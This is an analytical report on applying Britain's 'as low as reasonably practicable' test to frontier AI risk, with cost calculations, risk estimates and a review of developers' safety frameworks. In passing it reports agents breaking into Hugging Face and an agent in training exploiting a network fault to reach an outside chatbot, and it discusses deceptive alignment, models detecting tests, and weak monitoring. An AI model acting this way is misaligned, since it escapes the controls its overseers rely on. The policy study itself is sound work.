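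The gap has become more important as models have improved. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that a model was incapable of causing serious harm. A developer that can show this hardly needs to consider the cost of safeguards, because there is no dangerous capability to guard against. Once a model is capable enough, the developer must argue instead that controls will contain it, that it can be trusted, or that other AI systems' assessments show it is safe. The developer then needs to know how much control is enough. By August 2026 this was a practical question for hacking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's framework.

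One of their suggestions would help make ALARP workable for AI. Regulators could study the methods in good safety cases and turn them into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. These rules would serve the same purpose as HSE's relevant good practice, which most duty holders can follow instead of doing the calculation. Only developers at the frontier would have to argue from first principles.

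### Costs that fall on other people

The York group's main proposal, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), covers any AI system, from a narrow medical tool to a frontier model. It proposes a safety case that is "balanced, integrated and grounded". The technical part covers the model, a second part covers the system around it, and an ethical argument at the top addresses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers and operators would maintain the case throughout the system's life, and the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, would have a say in the trade-offs.

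Habli and colleagues propose "a proportionate approach to risk reduction" rather than gross disproportion. Their standard covers more kinds of sacrifice than the British test. Suppose a developer could catch more would-be weapon makers by having staff read every conversation. The developer would pay the staff, but the users would lose their privacy. The sacrifice in *Edwards* is the owner's money, time and trouble, so a developer applying ALARP could justify the measure without counting the users' loss. Habli and colleagues want safety cases to address such losses openly, so that developers do not unjustifiably sacrifice fairness or personal autonomy for safety.

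They also ask who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. Their ethical argument rules out, for example, a system that exposes one group to risk without benefiting it. ALARP has no direct equivalent of this requirement, although HSE's stricter limit for the public reflects a similar concern for people who bear a risk for the sake of others.

Proportionality is less helpful for deciding when to stop reducing risk. One example in the paper is a model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In tests on past cases, the original model recommended a large, sudden change in the dose of one drug 35% of the time, compared with 3% for doctors. After the researchers changed the model's inputs and penalised such jumps during training, the figure fell to 8%. They present this large improvement as an example of a systematic approach to safety. But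 ALARP would then require them to ask what getting from 8% to 3% would involve, and to do it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm avoided.

### The risk owner's decision

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies British safety practice to frontier models more directly than any other paper. It considers the dangers of deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others, and of a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

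Feakins and colleagues give ALARP one paragraph, mainly to answer the worry that any chance of human extinction makes the severity of the risk infinite. The "risk owner", roughly the duty holder, applies the test and may deploy a system if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They describe this as something the risk owner might choose. British law is stricter, because the duty holder has to be able to prove in court that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Without a court or regulator to review the decision, the risk owner would be approving it alone.

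Their example of reducing the weapons risk shows what a full ALARP argument would have to add. The developer first observes that its training data include material relevant to such weapons, and that it cannot remove all of this material because there is too much data. It therefore trains the model on human feedback, which is imperfect, and adds "deliberative alignment", a method of teaching the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. It then records the remaining risk and any side effects it is willing to accept, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

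But a developer that cannot remove all the dangerous material may still reasonably be able to remove more. Under ALARP, it would have to consider another round of filtering and justify skipping it, even if it also planned to train the model to refuse. Feakins and colleagues themselves mention changing the early stages of training as a way to limit these capabilities.

Their fuller case study addresses both dangers, supporting its argument with evidence about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It does not give a cost for any of the controls. Its top-level goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Read literally, this allows no residual risk, which is stricter than ALARP and probably impossible to prove.

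The paper's most useful point for ALARP is its criticism of earlier work on AI safety cases, including that of Buhl and colleagues, for concentrating on the moment of deployment. Feakins and colleagues say an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and not just because it did not crash in tests. Leaving safety measures late can also make them more expensive. A developer that waits until a model is finished may have to train it again to remove dangerous knowledge, much as adding equipment to an existing chemical plant costs more than including it in the original design. The measure may then look grossly disproportionate only because the developer left it late. Applying the test before training would prevent this.

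### What the advocates expect the test to achieve

Three reasons for using ALARP recur in this literature, though not every paper gives all three. The first is that the duty to reduce risk continues after a developer meets a threshold. A developer that had reduced the risk of a biological attack to just below the limit would still have to consider a cheap filter that would reduce it further.

The second reason is that the requirements adapt as methods improve, without new legislation. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards for much the same reason.

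Third, the developer has to provide the justification. Buhl and colleagues think this makes sense because developers know more about their models than regulators do, and the few companies at the frontier can afford the work.

The second and third reasons also apply to standards other than ALARP. Koessler and colleagues cite adaptability in favour of risk thresholds, since a regulator that limits the risk can leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. The burden of justification comes with any safety case, whatever standard the case has to meet. Only the continuing duty clearly favours ALARP over a well-chosen threshold.

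However, ALARP requires more estimates than a threshold does. Both require an estimate of the risk, which Koessler and colleagues already consider too unreliable to settle a decision. ALARP also requires estimates of how much each further safeguard would reduce the risk and how much money and time it would take. Rough figures are good enough for deciding on a cheap filter that obviously works, but not on a six-month delay.

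Putting the burden on developers does not ensure that they report their figures honestly. Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk. They suggest, among other remedies, dividing the estimate between several assessors so that nobody can easily steer the total towards a convenient answer. For example, one assessor would consider only how much a model helps an attacker to plan a biological weapon, and another how much it helps with acquiring the materials. Under ALARP, someone would also have to check the estimated costs of safety measures, because a developer can escape the duty by exaggerating them.

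### What developers promise instead

Frontier developers mostly use methods other than ALARP to decide what risk to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists ALARP among the established methods, but finds that the industry usually relies on capability thresholds and increasingly on "marginal risk", the extra risk over some baseline. Developers choose different baselines. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes models that rivals are expected to release, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

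OpenAI's documents use language close to that of ALARP but do not adopt the test. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

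OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with Californian and European law. It covers risks such as a model materially contributing to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI promises safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk". If the residual risk is above "acceptable levels", the company will not deploy the model without further measures. If the risk is within those levels, with a safety margin, the company may deploy the model.

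"Proportionate" here means that greater risks call for stronger safeguards, as Lord Justice Tucker thought in *Edwards*. But the sections on accepting and mitigating risk do not require OpenAI to compare the cost of a further safeguard with the risk it would remove. Once the risk is acceptable, the company could leave out a cheap and effective safeguard and still comply. The framework does resemble the British approach in putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

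Other developers' published wording differs, but the passages that researchers have quoted do not contain the British test either:

- **Google** promised in 2018 that it would proceed with an application that carried a material risk of harm only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague threshold. It also weighs the whole application, so a very useful product could pass even if it lacked a cheap safeguard.
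- **Anthropic** has committed itself to safeguards "that scale with potential risks". Habli and colleagues welcome this as consistent with traditional safety engineering, but it does not say when a safeguard costs too much.
- **Meta** limited its framework to catastrophic outcomes that are plausible, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, according to the text in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). An outcome that people can already bring about with existing tools is outside the framework, even if Meta could cheaply make it less likely.

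OpenAI published its most recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes the contents. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board committee oversees them. If the evidence does not meet the required standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

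OpenAI also trains frontier models without an internet connection and has built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It is working to reduce that delay to zero. Under ALARP, it could stop when the cost of removing another second would be grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. Because the comparison has to be made from the position before an accident, a court would also want to know whether OpenAI could have disconnected its training systems before July, and what that would have cost.

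At least part of that sacrifice is measurable, because a company that has already paused its work has some idea of what another pause would cost. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. It then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent layers of protection.

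OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that same month, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from outside the training team must write a "dissent report" looking for flaws in the argument, and the team must respond. The research, safety and science leaders who review the case can each veto the run.

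This is a more serious internal check than the Nimrod safety case received. It would also be a natural place to apply ALARP, because the dissent report could list the safeguards that the team left out, and the team would then have to justify each omission. But the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, and the guidelines give no outsider the power to reject the team's answers.

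## What does the calculation give for a catastrophic model risk?

In this hypothetical example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone misuses a model to kill 10,000 people, which is ten deaths a year on average. A safeguard that halves this chance would prevent an average of five deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, slightly less than HSE's current value, the safeguard is worth £10 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must adopt it unless it costs more than £100 million a year.

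### Changing the inputs

That limit depends on the starting chance of 1 in 1,000 and the 10,000 deaths, and a developer knows neither with much confidence. The limit falls to £1 million if the starting chance is 1 in 100,000 and rises to £1 billion if it is 1 in 100. If the event would kill 10 million people, each of these limits is a thousand times higher.

The table applies these limits to two measures. One is a monitoring system that costs £20 million a year. The other is a six-month delay to the model's release that costs the developer £2 billion in lost sales, assuming for now that such losses count. Each would halve the risk in the first year (the delay because the model would be available for only half the year).

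| Deaths | Yearly chance | Spending limit | £20 million monitoring | £2 billion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | £1 million | Not required | Not required |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | £10 million | Not required | Not required |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £100 million | Required | Not required |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | £1 billion | Required | Not required |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | £1 billion | Required | Not required |
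| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | £10 billion | Required | Required |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | £100 billion | Required | Required |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 | £1 trillion | Required | Required |

The developer must install the monitoring in six of the eight cases. The exceptions are the two in which the event is the smaller one and its probability is at most 1 in 10,000. The result for the delay is much less stable. It differs between the two halves of the table, and in two of the cases where the developer need not delay, the cost is only twice the limit, which is well within the error HSE expects in the inputs.

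Lowering the disproportion factor to 1, as in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, changes only two of the sixteen verdicts. The developer would no longer have to do the monitoring in the original example, or accept the delay where there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10 million deaths. A developer would gain far more from persuading a court that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100,000, not 1 in 100, than from winning an argument about what "gross" means.

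A developer that is unsure which of the four probabilities is right can't simply pick one from the middle either. If it thinks them equally likely, the average is about 1 in 360, and the limit for 10,000 deaths is £278 million. Nine-tenths of that comes from the 1 in 100 figure. To justify a low limit, the developer would need evidence that this figure is very unlikely to be right.

The third input is how well the safeguard works. If the monitoring removed 5% of the risk instead of 50%, the limit in the original example would be £10 million and the developer would not have to install the monitoring. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a way to estimate how much risk a safeguard removes. Testers try to get round the safeguards, and the developer records how long it takes them. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would put in that much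 effort, and compares the risk with no AI assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. The safety case reports how much higher the risk is with the protected assistant than with no assistant. For ALARP, the developer instead needs the risk from the unprotected assistant minus the risk from the protected one, which is the risk the safeguard removes.

### What real safeguards cost

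The best figures on the burden of a safeguard are for classifiers, which are AI models that check conversations for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and made the model refuse 0.38% more requests in a sample of 5,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system's successor adds about 1% to the computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Most of the saving comes from screening in two stages. A check that needs very little computing, and reuses calculations the model has already made, covers every conversation. A classifier that needs more computing then examines only the suspicious ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this takes a fortieth of the computing needed for a single classifier that reads every exchange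 in context.

For a developer that spends £1 billion a year on running its models, the first version would cost £237 million a year and the second about £10 million. If each halved the risk in the original example, the first would exceed the £100 million limit and the second would fall well within it. A developer that had correctly rejected classifiers in early 2025 would therefore have had to adopt the cheaper version once it existed.

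Classifiers are unusually easy to cost because a developer can run the same model with and without them. A developer that delays a release can't directly measure what it lost by waiting, so the £2 billion in the table would in practice be an estimate by the company that wants to avoid the delay.

A rule from information security gives a much smaller budget than ALARP. The economists Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more on security than about 37% of the loss it expects without protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to controls on AI agents and concludes that an organisation should spend no more than about a third of the expected harm. In the original example the expected harm is £20 million a year, so the 37% cap would be £7.4 million, and the £20 million monitoring system would count as "over-insuring".

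Gordon and Loeb looked for the spending that leaves a firm best off when each extra pound buys less protection than the last, whereas ALARP sets the most that a duty holder must spend to protect people who may get nothing from the product. The 37% rule also depends on returns falling in the way Gordon and Loeb assumed. If a single £8 million system halved the risk, it would prevent £10 million of harm a year, so it would be worth buying even though it broke the rule.

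### Published estimates of the risk

Researchers have begun to publish the kind of risk estimate that the formula needs. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) models the chance that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model multiplies estimates of how many people have the relevant background, how many of them could make a virus, how many would escape detection, how many would try, how often an attack would spread, and how many people would then die.

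In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, which means some 12,000 extra deaths a year on average. At £2 million each, a safeguard that halved this extra risk would be worth £12 billion a year, and the limit would be £120 billion. The developer would have to accept both the monitoring and the delay. (Righetti values the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, because the American figure for a life is more than three times the British one.)

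Those deaths are worldwide, and the question of whether a duty holder must count deaths abroad never arose in the cases about British mines and factories. Britain has a little under 1% of the world's population, so if only British deaths counted, the limit would be about £1 billion. The developer would still need the monitoring but could refuse the delay. The low end of Righetti's range for the extra damage is about a tenth of the central estimate. Using it would reduce the limit for British deaths to around £100 million, still five times the cost of the monitoring.

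Eleven experts and forecasters reviewed the model, and their median answers were close to Righetti's. This agreement is less reassuring because they had read a draft of the reasoning first, and for several inputs some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. Their uncertainty also grew at each step, from about a factor of 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, to 100 for the chance of an epidemic, to 1,000 for the expected deaths.

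In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger group of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters who had not seen that reasoning. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, according to the study's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

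The forecasters also estimated what safeguards would achieve, which matters more for ALARP than the level of risk alone. The median expert put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. This fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against users who try to get round the safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Even if each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, these measures would prevent 850 deaths a year on average. Preventing those deaths is worth £1.7 billion a year, which gives a spending limit of £17 billion a year for the whole package. A developer controls only part of the package, so its own limit would be lower.

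In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year in harm from hacking. Using their own provisional judgements as inputs, they multiplied the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtracted the harm that would have happened without AI. Almost $50 billion of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes, and it doesn't account for defenders' use of AI against them. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of this part, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

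The exact figure hardly matters for a cheap safeguard, because removing even 1% of $31 billion is worth over $300 million a year. But most of this harm is financial, so it would fall outside a duty like section 3 of the 1974 Act.

A single total can also hide which safeguard would help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore separates three effects of AI: attacks succeed more often, attackers can launch more of them, and they can target richer and better defended victims. Limiting the number of requests per user would mainly reduce the number of attacks. A developer that used only the total could credit that limit with reducing all three effects.

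Anterola and colleagues declined to give a figure for biological weapons because they thought the evidence too thin. Righetti gave one with a very wide range. That range is more useful than no figure for a cheap measure such as the monitoring, which passes the test across most of it. It is little more useful for the delay, because it runs from far below £2 billion to far above it and so does not settle whether the delay passes.

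### A value made for small risks

The £2 million per death comes from what people would pay to avoid small risks to themselves. The philosopher Wolff asks whether the value should stay the same when the risk is larger, and there is good reason to think it shouldn't. Someone who would take £200 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is using a value of £2 million per death. At the same rate, they would accept a 50% chance of death for £1 million, which hardly anyone would do.

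People also cannot pay more than they have. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that standard American values for preventing a death imply that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying, more than a year's output per head. If death were certain, the British value would imply paying about £140 trillion to save the whole population, more than forty years of national output.

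This objection is weaker than it looks for most cases in the table, because the risk to each person matters, not the number of deaths. An event that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million of the world's 8 billion people gives each person an average yearly risk of death of 1 in 800,000. That is smaller than many risks for which officials already use the value.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply American valuations of preventing a death to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They consider a $400 billion programme to reduce the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. It would cut the chance of such a disaster over ten years by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 1 in 1,800, which is several times the change typically used in valuation surveys but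 still small. The programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth at least $646 billion after heavy discounting. It therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis without a disproportion factor.

A more serious problem is that the official value assumes everyone else carries on as before. After a single death at work, the victim's colleagues, hospital and pension scheme still function. An epidemic that killed a tenth of the population would damage all of them, and adding up individual deaths leaves out that damage. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) instead expresses mass death as an equivalent fall in consumption. It finds that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of a year's consumption, partly because pandemics can also cause deep recessions.

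A literature review for ICSI, a French industrial safety institute, found more evidence against than for HSE's assumption that people are especially averse to many deaths at once.

For risks as large as a few per cent, economists drop the fixed price per death and ask how much consumption people would give up, and their answers vary enormously. According to DT Next, an Indian newspaper, most of the scenarios Jones modelled justified spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI risk, and the average was 8%. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), removing an immediate 10% risk of extinction is worth 70% or more of yearly consumption. That figure assumes that extra consumption loses its value slowly as people grow richer, at the lowest rate the study considers. At higher rates, society would give up nearly everything to avoid the risk, or would not build the technology.

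These are budgets for a whole society. To use them to decide on a safeguard, a developer would also need to know how much of the risk that safeguard would remove.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. The official value excludes them because it is based on what living people would pay to protect themselves. Including them can completely change the result.

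Suppose a safeguard halves a 1 in a billion yearly chance of extinction, a risk that most people would dismiss. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, it prevents four deaths a year on average, so with a factor of 10 the spending limit is £80 million a year. If extinction would also prevent ten trillion future people from living, and each counts equally, the limit is about £100 billion a year.

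Shulman and Thornley say that this reasoning "overshoots". A government that followed it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting medical care to pay for sealed underground refuges, and voters would not accept this. They also argue that governments lose little by leaving future people out of the calculation, because the interests of living people already justify spending far more on reducing risk than governments do now.

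Discounting makes the effect much smaller. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for ever, and the value of each life fell by 1.5% for every year until birth, all future lives together would count for slightly more than the 8 billion people alive now, so the limit would roughly double. HSE uses this effective rate for safety benefits, although it notes that lower rates apply beyond thirty years, which would raise the total. But discounting at 1.5% also makes a death in 500 years count for less than a thousandth of a death today, and many philosophers reject that. Klement reports in *preventing the terminator scenario* that, in Jones's model, giving weight to later generations can raise the justified spending to 29.5% of national output a year.

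### If the severity is infinite

If the future is not discounted and humanity's future has no end, the loss from extinction has no upper limit. Feakins and colleagues think ALARP eases this problem of infinite severity, because the risk owner may stop adding safeguards once their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

If the severity is infinite, even a one in a trillion chance of it is an infinite expected loss, and any safeguard that lowers that chance has an infinite expected benefit. No finite cost can then be disproportionate to the benefit, let alone grossly disproportionate. The developer would have to take every measure that lowered the chance at all, including not building the model.

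The comparison would also stop distinguishing between safeguards. A filter that removed 1% of the chance of extinction and a redesign that removed 90% would both have an infinite benefit. And if withholding the model also carried some chance of extinction, perhaps because it would have helped to stop a pandemic, both sides of the comparison would be infinite and neither could be shown to outweigh the other.

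A risk owner who deploys the model anyway must therefore be relying on something other than ALARP. They could ignore chances below some level, much as the law ignores fanciful risks. The difficulty, as Price (2023) explains in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. If the disaster is infinitely bad, no chance of it is small enough to ignore.

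Another option is to stop weighing costs against the harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) attributes this approach to the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and asks regulators to find the cheapest way to achieve it. This works even if the severity is infinite, because the regulator only compares the costs of different methods. But someone has to choose the margin first, and the gross disproportion test can't be used to choose it.

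The remaining option is to treat the severity as finite, which the decision described by Feakins and colleagues does implicitly. Suppose a developer refuses to spend £1 billion on a measure that would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, because the cost is more than ten times the benefit. The developer has then valued extinction at less than £100 trillion. At £2 million per life, the value is about £140 trillion for the population of Britain alone and £16,000 trillion for everyone now alive. On the worldwide figure, the measure is worth £16 billion, and the developer would have to pay for it even without a disproportion factor. If the measure cut the chance by only one in a billion, it would be worth £16 million and the developer could refuse. The outcome depends on which reduction is correct, and developers cannot yet determine that by testing a model.

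## What can a developer do when the risk cannot be estimated?

HSE has long had to choose precautions against hazards whose risks nobody could measure. Its examples in 2001 included genetically modified organisms and chemicals that might cause cancer. It did not accept the lack of a reliable estimate as a reason to do nothing, so its methods are a sensible place for an AI developer to start.

### HSE's methods for uncertain risks

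HSE separates uncertainty about how likely harm is from uncertainty about how bad it would be. If both are fairly well understood, the analyst makes a conventional risk assessment and tests the assumptions. As the likelihood becomes harder to estimate, HSE gives more weight to the consequences, and at the extreme it assumes the event will happen. If the consequences are unclear, the analyst constructs credible scenarios, ranging from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible. For example, an analyst who doesn't know whether a chemical causes cancer assumes it does, and the chemical comes under very strict controls.

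If tests cannot settle whether a model would help a beginner make a virus, the developer could likewise assume that it would and that someone will try, and choose safeguards accordingly.

A developer could not put a worst-case assumption into the cost formula, because almost any safeguard would pass. If an attack that kills 10,000 people is certain to happen this year, a safeguard that halves the chance is worth £10 billion, and a disproportion factor of 10 raises the spending limit to £100 billion. Assuming the worst helps a developer decide what kind of controls it needs, but helps very little in deciding when it can stop adding them.

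Britain's limits on hazardous substances at work show one way to control a risk that cannot be estimated. Officials often could not say how much exposure to a substance raised a worker's chance of disease, so they limited the exposure instead. Under the system HSE described in 2001, they looked for a level at which studies had found no harm, then set the limit using safety factors that allowed for poor data or for differences between animals and people. Some substances, including many that cause cancer, had no identifiable safe level. For these, officials set a maximum that even the workplaces where exposure was hardest to control could reasonably achieve, and employers had to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable.

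Developers' capability thresholds similarly substitute for measuring the risk. If the rule for substances with no safe level applied to AI, developers would also have to keep looking for reasonable safeguards even when a model is below the threshold.

Sensitivity analysis is useful when data are sparse, as they are for AI catastrophes, but less useful when the whole model of the danger may be wrong or when small initial differences lead to very different outcomes. In such cases, HSE relies on peer review and openness to rival explanations. It concedes that the worst difficulties arise when nobody can test those explanations, so that everything depends on expert judgement and on how the experts were chosen; at a frontier developer, most of those experts are employees.

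HSE uses "ignorance" to mean not knowing that a relevant factor exists. No range of estimates can allow for a danger that nobody has thought of. HSE's remedy is to involve people from many disciplines and expose the analysis to outside criticism early, which is difficult for a company that regards its methods as trade secrets.

Two of HSE's other warnings apply to model testing. The first is that an absence of evidence of risk is not evidence that the risk is absent, although a long and thorough search that finds nothing may be some evidence. That evidence is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own case. The second is that inspecting a component more often makes engineers surer of its chance of failing but does not reduce that chance unless they repair something. Similarly, running a hundred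 more tests does not make a model safer until the developer acts on the results.

HSE expects more rigorous arguments as the risk rises, but uncertainty is generally greatest for rare and severe events. A frontier developer would therefore have to meet the most demanding standard of argument with some of the weakest evidence. Most duty holders avoid this difficulty by following good practice.

### Does frontier AI have good practice to follow?

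Developers have practices in common. The independent evaluator METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (last updated December 2025).

| What the policy contains | Policies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
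| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

This agreement is mostly limited to the policies' headings. A British standard for machine guards can specify how small a gap must be to keep fingers out, whereas these policies call for safeguards but leave each company to design its own. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Microsoft's has no such date. Google DeepMind's policy covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), while Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

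The policies have also changed since the survey. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A third of the policies already lacked conditions for halting development, and a company that has them can evidently weaken them when they become inconvenient.

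HSE has not accepted any of these policies as relevant good practice, so a British developer would have to work from first principles for much of the risk. HSE says that industries that must submit safety cases are especially likely to lack good practice covering every risk, so frontier AI would not be unusual in this.

A developer can still borrow safety practices from comparable hazards. HSE considers good practice from similar circumstances if it is transferable, and computer security has established ways to isolate dangerous software and restrict access. The law itself could follow the regulations for laboratories that work with genetically modified microbes, which required them to apply accepted principles of good microbiological practice and to keep up with advances in science and technology. Parliament could write a similar rule for frontier models, but people would first have to agree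 on the principles.

Current practice at most companies might not be a good source for those principles. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than the current standard of assessing a single model at its public release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a check at public release would have come too late.

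### How competitors can keep the standard low

HSE warns that a practice may fall short even if the whole industry follows it. This warning matters most when companies are racing to release their products. Suppose each of five developers could spend two months testing its next model for hidden aims. A developer that did this alone would lose £300 million in sales, £250 million of it to rivals that released first. If all five did it, each would lose only £50 million. Without an agreement or a law, each has a reason to skip the tests. Soon skipping them is standard practice, and every developer can truthfully say that it does as much as the rest of the industry.

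Under the British test, that would be no defence. A duty that applied to all five would also reduce the sacrifice from £300 million to £50 million each, so tests that looked grossly disproportionate to one company might become reasonably practicable for all of them. The effect would be smaller if some rivals were in countries without the duty.

Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards. In a reply reproduced by Mowshowitz, Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it puts pressure on the rest of the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. Amodei cites the company's strong biological safeguards, which were commercially costly. The argument has some force, because companies will find it much harder to call a safeguard impracticable once a competitor has shown that it works. But Amodei also says the strategy works far better if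 Anthropic stays at the frontier, which limits how long it can delay for safety. One firm's stricter practice also does not bind its rivals until a regulator recognises it.

Developers sometimes take precautions despite competitive pressure. By September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing down their reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. But both did so after a run of incidents, whereas HSE's approach is supposed to produce precautions before anything goes wrong.

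### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 is one of the most detailed attempts by any developer to argue that its models' risk is low. It makes the argument mostly in words rather than numbers. For example, it calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to the company. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low", because of recent hacking incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

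In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

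The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the company may have had better evidence than the reviewers saw. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

If a developer had to prove its defence in a British criminal court with a review like this, it would need to show only that the defence was more likely than not to be true. METR's best guess would therefore help to establish that the risk was low, but it would not establish that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable. The prosecution could point to the weak monitoring, and the developer would then have to show what better monitoring would have cost and how little it would have reduced the risk. If it had never worked this out, it would be in much the position of the National Coal Board.

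The reason for the low risk also matters. A developer that relies on its model's limited abilities can no longer make that argument once it trains a more capable model, whereas a mine owner who relies on a strong roof can expect it to be about as strong next month. SC Media reported that by August, Anthropic was making heavy internal use of a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A developer in this position should have new safeguards ready before its next model needs them, particularly because its current safeguards have not yet had to prevent much.

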